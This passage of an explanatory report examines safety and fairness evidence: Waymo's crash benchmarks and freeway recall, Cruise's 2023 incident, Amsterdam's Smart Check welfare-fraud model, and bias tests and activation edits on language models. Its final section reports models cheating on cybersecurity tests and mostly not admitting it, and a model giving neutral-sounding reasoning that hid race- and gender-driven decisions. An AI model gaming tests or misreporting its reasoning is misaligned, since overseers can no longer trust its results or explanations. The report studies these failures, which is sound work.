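The human benchmark crash rate varies more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's rate varies less than twofold. The size of Waymo's crash reduction in each city therefore depends largely on the benchmark.

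Chance adds little uncertainty: with about 182 crashes, the 95% interval for the overall reduction is roughly 79% to 85% if the benchmark is exact. The benchmark is less certain. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. If robotaxis drive more at night than other cars, the comparison understates Waymo's safety advantage. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. According to Waymo, a study of insurance claims led by the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

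The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole difference. That is very unlikely, though an error of a few percentage points in the reduction is quite possible. Waymo has not driven enough miles to give a separate result for deaths.

The reduction also differs by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while the benchmark predicts 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, possibly because a car that drives well can still be hit from behind. Waymo's cars had 88 of these crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and they make up almost half of the cars' injury crashes.

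### Independent checks and criticism

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. Using crash reports from 2021 to 2024, the study counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

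The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they kept only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered across all companies. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the overall reduction would have been about 37%. But people fail to report around half of all crashes, including many that a reasonable person would report, so this test may have counted a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

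The two sources differ most on San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers and Waymo calculated 90% fewer injury crashes. They used different measures and years, and Waymo's adjustment for busy districts probably raises the benchmark considerably in that city. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), said the consistency of Waymo's results across locations supports its conclusions. IIHS criticized the federal reporting system, which requires operators to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

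*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that having fewer crashes than human drivers is not enough to make a robotaxi acceptably safe. The average crash rate can fall while risk shifts from one group of people to another, or while the cars do things that would count as negligent in a human driver.

### How much of the reduction comes from risk management

The 82% reduction is good evidence that the whole service is dependable on city streets. It comes from the sensors, the driving models, the maintenance, the remote staff who advise the cars, and the safety reviews working together. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the company's mix of sensors indispensable and says its safety data validate its approach to building AI. On its safety data page, Waymo says the same crash results help validate the safety case. Both claims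 may be true, but a single figure can't show how much each part of the service contributed. No comparable fleet has driven the same cars on the same streets without the reviews.

The human benchmark comes from the same areas where Waymo operates, which weakens the case that restricted operating areas explain its lower crash rate. Waymo also reports that its reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82% after it extended service to more complex places such as airports. Still, its cities get hardly any snow. If the company also suspends service in severe weather, its cars avoid some dangerous miles that the human benchmark includes.

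The reviews could be valuable and still account for little of the reduction, as an invented example shows. Suppose engineers propose ten versions of the software, eight with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles and two with 1.8. If all ten drove equally far, the average would be 0.84, or 78% below the human rate. If the Safety Board blocked the two worse versions, the average would fall to 0.6, or 84% below. The review would prevent more than a quarter of the remaining crashes but account for only six percentage points of the 84% reduction.

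Waymo could estimate part of the effect of risk management on crash rates. Favarò and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that single events have blocked releases before, so Waymo could publish the predicted crash rates of the software versions it rejected. The crash data it publishes now combine all software versions. Predictions for rejected versions would not capture the full effect of risk management, because hazard analysis also shapes the design before there is a version to reject.

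### The freeway pause of November 2026

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have had problems. The company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass a police car that was holding back traffic.

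California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways on 11 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, its second freeway halt of the year.

Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where a person directs traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). According to Rivers (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026), they covered all 4,488 cars. Hale (*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and notes that the federal filing contained no final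 repair.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, so these entries would not have raised its injury-crash rate even if the study had covered freeways. An average can hide this kind of transferred risk, because a mile driven through a work site without hitting anyone counts as safe even though the workers were in danger.

The reviews conducted before the freeway service began missed the fault, even though they cover traffic rules. Work zones may be particularly hard to test because a closure can last a single night and the layout of cones, signs and vehicles varies from one to the next.

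The operating limit worked before a repair was available, and it allowed city service to continue. In the formula for expected events, the software's rate of entering closed lanes per freeway mile stayed the same, but the number of freeway miles fell to zero. The recall put the fault on public record, but without a remedy it could not improve the software.

The freeway limit does little to address the other fault, because police also direct traffic by hand at ordinary intersections. Safety there depends on a software update, which Waymo had already installed, according to one report cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

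Waymo's own risk management was only partly responsible for containing the freeway fault. The company could have suspended the service itself after its cars entered closed lanes on 5 November, but it paused the service nationwide only after the state's order. The earlier halt had not prevented the November incidents either. Once Waymo has a repair, a good test would be to compare how often its cars enter closed lanes, per closure encountered, before and after the update.

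The state's restriction remains until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, handled a serious failure much worse. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

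Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the car. Exponent found that the software mistook the collision for a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian. Because of these errors, pulling over added to her injuries, although it is normally a safety measure that gets a damaged car out of traffic.

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The next month Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after a crash like this. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing was unlikely to reveal such a rare fault, so Cruise would have had to find it through hazard analysis or simulation.

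The failure to report the dragging was a separate problem. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met federal regulators the next day. Staff planned to let a video show what had happened, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The investigators blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and a hostile attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators in those meetings. Quinn Emanuel's client paid for the report, and the regulators' own findings were harsher. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports, and admitted to federal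 prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

A regulator can limit a service to the conditions in which it works only if the company reports where it fails. California barred Waymo from freeways but let its city service continue, whereas Cruise lost permission to run any driverless cars in the state. Honest reporting would not have prevented the Cruise car from dragging a pedestrian, and the software update did not fix the problems in Cruise's leadership. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

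IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars between 2021 and 2024. Without Cruise's mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether its crash rate was high or low.

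## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, built with all three practices

In 2019, the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose a readable model, tested it for bias, took outside advice, tried it on live applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. When Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the code and documents, the city handed them over immediately. Waymo, by contrast, publishes its crash data but not the safety case behind its releases.

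### What the city wanted

A caseworker reads every application for benefits in Amsterdam and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit the person's home unannounced. An investigation may delay much-needed payments. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story that Lighthouse Reports produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

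The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and treat groups more equally. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

Another Dutch algorithm had helped the national government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam therefore consulted its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, the city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. The model's output was only advisory. One employee would check whether a flagged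 application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

### How the model adds up 15 features

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a newer version of the additive models that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) explains how this kind of model learns. The software makes a very small correction to one feature's curve, moves on to the next feature, and goes through the whole list many times. Because each correction is tiny, the order of the features doesn't matter, and related features share the credit for a pattern.

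As in the pneumonia model, the software reads one number per feature from the finished curves, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Smart Check's 15 features included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Here is an invented applicant:

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.00 |
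| Earlier benefits | +0.25 |
| Assets | −0.20 |
| Addresses on file | +0.40 |
| The other 12 features together | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.35 |

The score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.35), or 0.59, so Smart Check flags the application. Without the contribution from addresses, the score would be 0.49 and the application would pass. An applicant who learned this could check whether the city's list of addresses was correct.

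The city probably lost little accuracy by choosing a readable model. In Nori and colleagues' own test on US incomes, their model had an AUROC of 0.928, and three less readable methods had 0.903 to 0.928. The model's curves show how the number of addresses changes a score, but not whether immigrants tend to have more addresses on file. The city had left out nationality, gender and age and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. To find out whether that had worked, it had to compare results between groups.

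### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports published results for the first version of the city's model. In these results, a "positive" is an application that city staff considered worth investigating, which may involve an honest mistake rather than fraud.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
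| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The reason lies in the base rates, which the table doesn't state but which follow from it. The false positive share divides the wrong flags by all applicants, and the false positive rate divides the same wrong flags by the applicants who didn't need investigating. Dividing the first by the second therefore gives the share who didn't need investigating:

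- Dutch: 13.70 / 25.86 = 53%, so the base rate is about 47%.
- Non-Dutch: 17.68 / 43.88 = 40%, so the base rate is about 60%.

With the base rates, the results can be written out for 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Worth investigating, missed | 261 | 243 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Not worth investigating, left alone | 393 | 226 |

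The model wrongly flagged 177 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants whose applications had no problems to find, a high false positive rate of 44%. It correctly flagged another 354 non-Dutch applicants, so wrong flags made up a smaller share of all flags in this group than among Dutch applicants.

The model wasn't very accurate for either group. It classified 60% of Dutch applicants and 58% of non-Dutch applicants correctly. Flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have been correct slightly more often than the model was for that group.

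The base rates of 47% and 60% almost certainly don't describe ordinary applicants. Staff flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population, so the rates fit a selected set, such as past investigations, much better. They also reflect investigators' conclusions, which may be wrong. If investigators judged non-Dutch people more harshly, part of the 13-point difference comes from that bias. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) warns practitioners against using base-rate shifts to dismiss legitimate concerns that have other sources.

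Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but equal shares would not have protected innocent applicants in both groups equally. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

### What the impossibility results rule out

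As in the invented clinic, different base rates meant that an imperfect model could not score equally on all of these measures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that they are tied together, where p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

FDR is the false discovery rate and FNR is the false negative rate. In Amsterdam's figures, p / (1 − p) is 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. If the two groups had the same FDR and FNR, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have to be 1.67 times the rate for Dutch applicants.

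Chouldechova was writing about the COMPAS reoffending score. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The score's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both findings could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

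*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores. Let x be the average score of people without the predicted property and y the average score of people with it. If the score is calibrated in a group, then:

(1 − p)x + py = p

If x and y must be the same in both groups and the base rates differ, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

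People often take these results to mean more than they do. Lighthouse Reports compares fairness to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The theorems say only that the gaps can't all be zero. They can all shrink. Suppose better information let the model correctly flag 50 more Dutch applicants in every 1,000 while wrongly flagging 20 more, with no change for non-Dutch applicants. Its accuracy for Dutch applicants would rise from 60% to 63%, and every gap would narrow:

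| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First version | With better information |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 4.2 |

Some of this narrowing is levelling down, because the model would also wrongly flag more Dutch people for investigation. The trade-off is much harder to avoid when a developer only changes the thresholds of an existing model.

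A model can also have small gaps between groups on several measures at once. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) counted the combinations of error rates that keep two groups within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, it found many workable combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%. Amsterdam's base rates fall in that range. For instance, a model could find 68% of the cases worth investigating in both groups, with false positive rates of 20% and 25% and false discovery rates of 25% and 20%. Smart Check found only 44% and 59% of such cases in the two groups, so it would have had to improve a lot to match this example.

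Bell and colleagues also found workable selections of people in 14 of the 16 comparisons in their main table of real-data results. But their search used the known outcomes to pick those people, so it shows that a fair selection exists, but not that a trained model could find it. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) come closer to practice in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. They adjusted models' decisions after training and improved three incompatible measures together with little loss of performance.

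*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because even when a model passes every test, the groups can still differ in ways the list doesn't measure.

### Reweighting the training data

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In this "pre-pilot", the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

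The team also measured errors in the existing process, which few developers do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias from the model and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by Western and non-Western nationality. In the method of Kamiran and Calders, the labels stay as they are but some records count for more than others. The documentation for the Holistic AI software library gives the weight for each combination of group and label:

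weight = expected share of records / observed share of records

The expected share is the proportion of records that each combination of group and label would have if group and label were unrelated. Suppose there are 500 Western and 500 non-Western records, and half of all 1,000 are positive. Each combination should then have 250 records.

| Group and label | Observed | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
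| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

The developer then retrains the model, multiplying each record's error by its weight. Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 50%, so a feature correlated only with nationality doesn't improve the model's predictions. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions, though it may have used a different formula.

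Reweighting doesn't correct wrong labels. If an investigator unfairly marked someone as suspicious, that record stays in the data and only counts for less, as does every accurate record in the same category. Narla cites a hiring study as a warning. Sariola and colleagues (2026) resampled data to equalise base rates, and the usual measures then showed parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

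At first the correction seemed to work. The false positive share became almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and in the city's internal tests Smart Check was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to its entry in the Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Lighthouse Reports found two side effects. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, with parents worse off. The city missed the second problem because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children, as a spokesperson later confirmed.

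### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, with real consequences for applicants. Published accounts give different dates for the pilot, all between spring and late summer. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city had built the model to reduce investigations, but they increased, and the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed. A small gap in testing did not guarantee a small gap in use, as was also the case with the X-ray models that hospitals moved to new sites.

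The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings. If the number of investigations rises and the share that find something stays the same, the number that find nothing must also rise. The two evaluations may have used different baselines.

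Caseworkers could have settled the matter by screening the same applications without seeing the model's scores, but accounts differ on whether anything like this happened. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, whereas the Pulitzer Center's story describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

The journalists' evidence has limits. European privacy law kept them from seeing individual records, so they sent code to city officials, who ran it and returned totals for groups defined by gender, age, nationality and parenthood. The journalists had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign of manipulation and the results largely matched internal reports. The city also couldn't reproduce its original division between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its earlier bias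 report by more than rounding would explain. The overall pattern is probably right, but small differences between groups are less certain.

### Why the results may have changed

Nobody has established the cause, but Lighthouse Reports makes a good case that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were positive, while staff flagged about 7% of cases in ordinary work. A model's flags are less often right where positives are rarer, as the clinic example showed. For example, suppose a model always finds 60% of the cases worth investigating and wrongly flags 30% of the others.

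| Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000 applicants | Wrong flags per 1,000 applicants | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 67% |
| 20% | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| 7% | 42 | 279 | 13% |

Amsterdam's real drop must have been smaller, because Smart Check's investigations succeeded about as often as the caseworkers'. Ordinary applications with nothing wrong are probably easier to clear than those a caseworker already found suspicious.

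The scores would also be too high. If half of the training cases were positive but only 7% of new applications are, and nothing else has changed, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real chance of about 9%. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

The city could have investigated this fault with little work and without scoring another applicant. Raising the threshold above 0.56 would only have removed flags from applications the model had already flagged, which staff should have checked. The city could therefore have used the pilot's records to calculate how many flags a higher threshold would have removed, and how many of those were wrong.

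A higher threshold might not have fixed the reversed bias, though. Reweighting may have caused it by overcorrecting. The weights came from past investigations, and if nationality and suspicion were less closely linked among new applicants, the same weights would push scores too far the other way.

The problem may also lie in the labels. The city admitted that deciding what was "worth investigating" involved subjective interpretation. If two investigators would disagree about the same application, no model can predict the label reliably, and a test partly measures agreement with whoever did the labelling. A false positive is a flag that an investigator rejected, so if investigators cleared Dutch applicants more readily, Dutch people would have more false positives whoever did the screening. That would fit the results of the caseworkers and the pilot, but not those of the first model.

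Chance could also account for some of it. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrong flags instead of 80, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would produce such a gap only about one time in 30. The reversal by nationality is a stronger sign that something had changed, because the first model had shown a clear gap the other way. Still, 1,600 applications were too few to measure moderate gaps precisely.

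### The people who wanted it stopped

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed Smart Check since before the first bias test. City staff presented the plan in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued but cut the number of variables and removed age. Explaining the variables to people outside the project led to these changes, which is some evidence that readability is useful, although nobody measured whether they made the model more accurate.

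Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected in principle to judging people by data on past behaviour. He also warned that reweighting by migration background would not guarantee fairness for narrower groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in particular postcodes. The journalists' totals aren't broken down by such combinations, so they can't confirm his prediction. The results for parents show that correcting one difference can leave another group worse off.

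In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Paul de Koning, who had managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, asked whether that money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

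### Whether stopping counts as a success

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the system failed even though the city followed all the advice in the responsible-AI playbook. This is a fair conclusion about the model itself. Readable curves, a bias correction and several impact assessments did not produce a screening tool that clearly outperformed caseworkers, and the correction may have created a new bias. An organisation that took the same steps but skipped the pilot would have put an unreliable model into regular use, with considerable documentation to support it.

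But risk management is also supposed to stop systems that don't work, and in Amsterdam it did. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud algorithm disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and it suspended the system only after reporters found bias. Amsterdam found its own problem within about 1,600 applications. Performance figures alone might have ended the project, since a tool meant to reduce investigations had increased them. But Groot Wassink cited the risk of discrimination as the reason for stopping, so the fairness test deserves credit for the decision.

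The city could have learned most of this at less risk to applicants by scoring live applications without acting on the scores and having staff check a random sample of those the model didn't flag. That sample would also have shown how many errors the model missed, which checking only flagged applications can't show.

Amsterdam went back to its earlier caseworker process after dropping Smart Check, so how much the decision helped depends on how the two compare. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that the city's own analysis had found the caseworker process biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and said her group had always maintained this. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had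 tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

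## Bias tests, internal inspection and incidents in language models

Smart Check performed one task, using 15 inputs to give a yes-or-no answer, yet Amsterdam's tests did not predict how it would behave on new applications. A general-purpose language model is much harder to test because it accepts any text, and its developer can't know in advance whether customers will use it to screen job applicants, write software or answer medical questions.

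A language model's behaviour also depends on the prompt. Combining four ways of telling a model not to discriminate, two answer formats, four employers and two standards (strict and ordinary) already gives 64 versions of one hiring prompt, and a model may be fair in some of them and unfair in others.

Many language models now work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser and take many steps without a person approving each one. An agent with an independent 1% chance of error at each step will complete 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that short tests may miss behaviour that appears only when a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or tools. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, OpenAI's Sheahan (2026) accepts that some failures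 will emerge only in real use, however much a developer tests beforehand.

### The same résumé with different names

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed how much the result of a bias test can depend on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked language models whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

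The researchers tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight ones, which anyone can download and examine (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). The table shows the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants, averaged over the four instructions.

| Prompt | Gap |
|---|---|
| Short prompt, open-weight models | Under about 2 points |
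| Meta's name, location and culture added, Mistral Small | 11 points |
| The same details, commercial models answering yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| The same details, commercial models reasoning before they answer | Not measurable |
| Reasoning first, but only the top 10% of candidates to be accepted | The gap returned |

The average gap across all the prompts reached 12 points, and the gap for one combination of model, details and instruction reached 15. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description of itself caused the gaps, but they stayed about the same when that language was removed.

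Deleting the names would not solve the problem, because the models also responded to other clues to race. They favoured applicants in alumni groups from Howard or Morehouse, historically Black colleges, over those in groups from Georgetown or Emory.

This kind of test is easier to interpret than Amsterdam's because the two groups have identical qualifications, so different base rates can't explain a gap. If a model invites a person under one name and rejects the same person under another, at least one of the decisions is wrong. The fairness test therefore also tests consistency, which is part of reliability.

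A gap in interview rates can understate how often a model's decisions depend on the applicant's name. Suppose that changing the names on 100 résumés turns eight rejections into interviews and three interviews into rejections. The gap is five percentage points, but 11 decisions depended on the name.

The prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, and nobody knew which applicants would have done the job well. Companies have also replaced most of these models since 2025, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to those in current models. The lesson about testing should still hold for newer models. An employer who checks a model with a short prompt and then uses a detailed one is relying on a test done under different conditions, as is a hospital that relies on another hospital's fairness test.

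### Editing the model's internal representations

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models themselves. As a language model reads, each layer of its network represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on artificial texts about members of two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the activations for each group.
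2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, u, along which the groups differ. (The researchers also scaled the numbers so that a few large ones didn't dominate.)
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations to the midpoint.

For activations v, the last step is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the position of v along the direction u. If texts about one group average 6 on this scale and texts about the other average 2, the midpoint is 4. A résumé at 5.5 and one at 2.5 both move to 4, and the rest of their activations don't change.

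The edit reduced the gaps to under one point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked on the college clues, although the researchers had derived the directions from artificial texts that stated race and gender explicitly. In prompts where a model had shown no bias, its acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

To see whether the edit damaged other abilities, they gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

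| Model | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The loss was negligible for the first two models, but the smallest model gave about 14% more wrong answers than before.

This is good evidence that an internal edit can correct bias more reliably than instructions. When Kim and colleagues removed similar information from chest X-ray models, the gaps between groups hardly changed. The results are compatible because the X-rays came from different patients with different rates of disease, whereas the résumés differed only in the clues the edit targeted.

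The study does not show whether the edited models would choose better employees, and MMLU does not measure this. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't edit it this way, because only the developer has access to the activations.

### Giving more weight to fair reasoning

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, corrected decisions without changing the model that made them. They had a language model write 32 separate lines of reasoning about each case. A common way to combine these is a majority vote. Hall and colleagues instead trained a second, small model to score every step of the reasoning for fairness, then weighted each of the 32 votes by its average score, r:

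weight ∝ e^(r / τ)

A lower τ gives fairness more weight. In one example, the model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. One line of reasoning treated race as neutral and scored 0.93 for fairness, while another cited race as a risk factor and scored 0.70. With τ set to 0.2, the first line's vote counted about 3.2 times as much as the second's.

With a small Llama model doing the reasoning, the results were encouraging:

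- On the COMPAS reoffending data, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%, with about the same accuracy.
- In judging whether online comments were toxic, accuracy rose by about four percentage points, and gaps related to religion and sexual orientation shrank by up to 40%.
- In guessing people's occupations from their biographies, the gap between men and women narrowed by more than 20%.

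Simply telling the model to avoid biased reasoning narrowed some gaps but made it much less accurate.

The majority vote used the same 32 lines of reasoning, so the improvement over it came from the weighting and not from extra computation. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to fairness. The training labels came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the researchers on 75% of a sample, while the researchers agreed with one another on 88%. GPT-4o-mini sometimes marked incoherent steps as biased, so the model trained on its labels may have learned to give less weight to muddled reasoning in general. That would improve accuracy whether or not the reasoning was unfair.

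The method also worked on a Mistral model not used in the training, except on COMPAS, where accuracy rose by more than 10% but the gap in how often the model identified actual reoffenders was wider than with a majority vote.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general language models with a specialised hiring model and concluded that a well-designed model can be both fair and accurate. This counters the idea that improving one always reduces the other. But comparing different models doesn't show that making a particular model fairer makes it more accurate. Hall and colleagues' experiment tests this more directly.

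### Written reasoning and internal activity

Scoring a model's reasoning for fairness can detect only bias that the model writes down, and the models in Karvonen and Marks' tests didn't write theirs down. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either as a factor and gave only neutral-sounding justifications.

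A model's written reasoning is part of its output and, like a heat map, can leave out what determined the answer. Asking the model directly is no more reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught five models cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not acknowledge it when asked.

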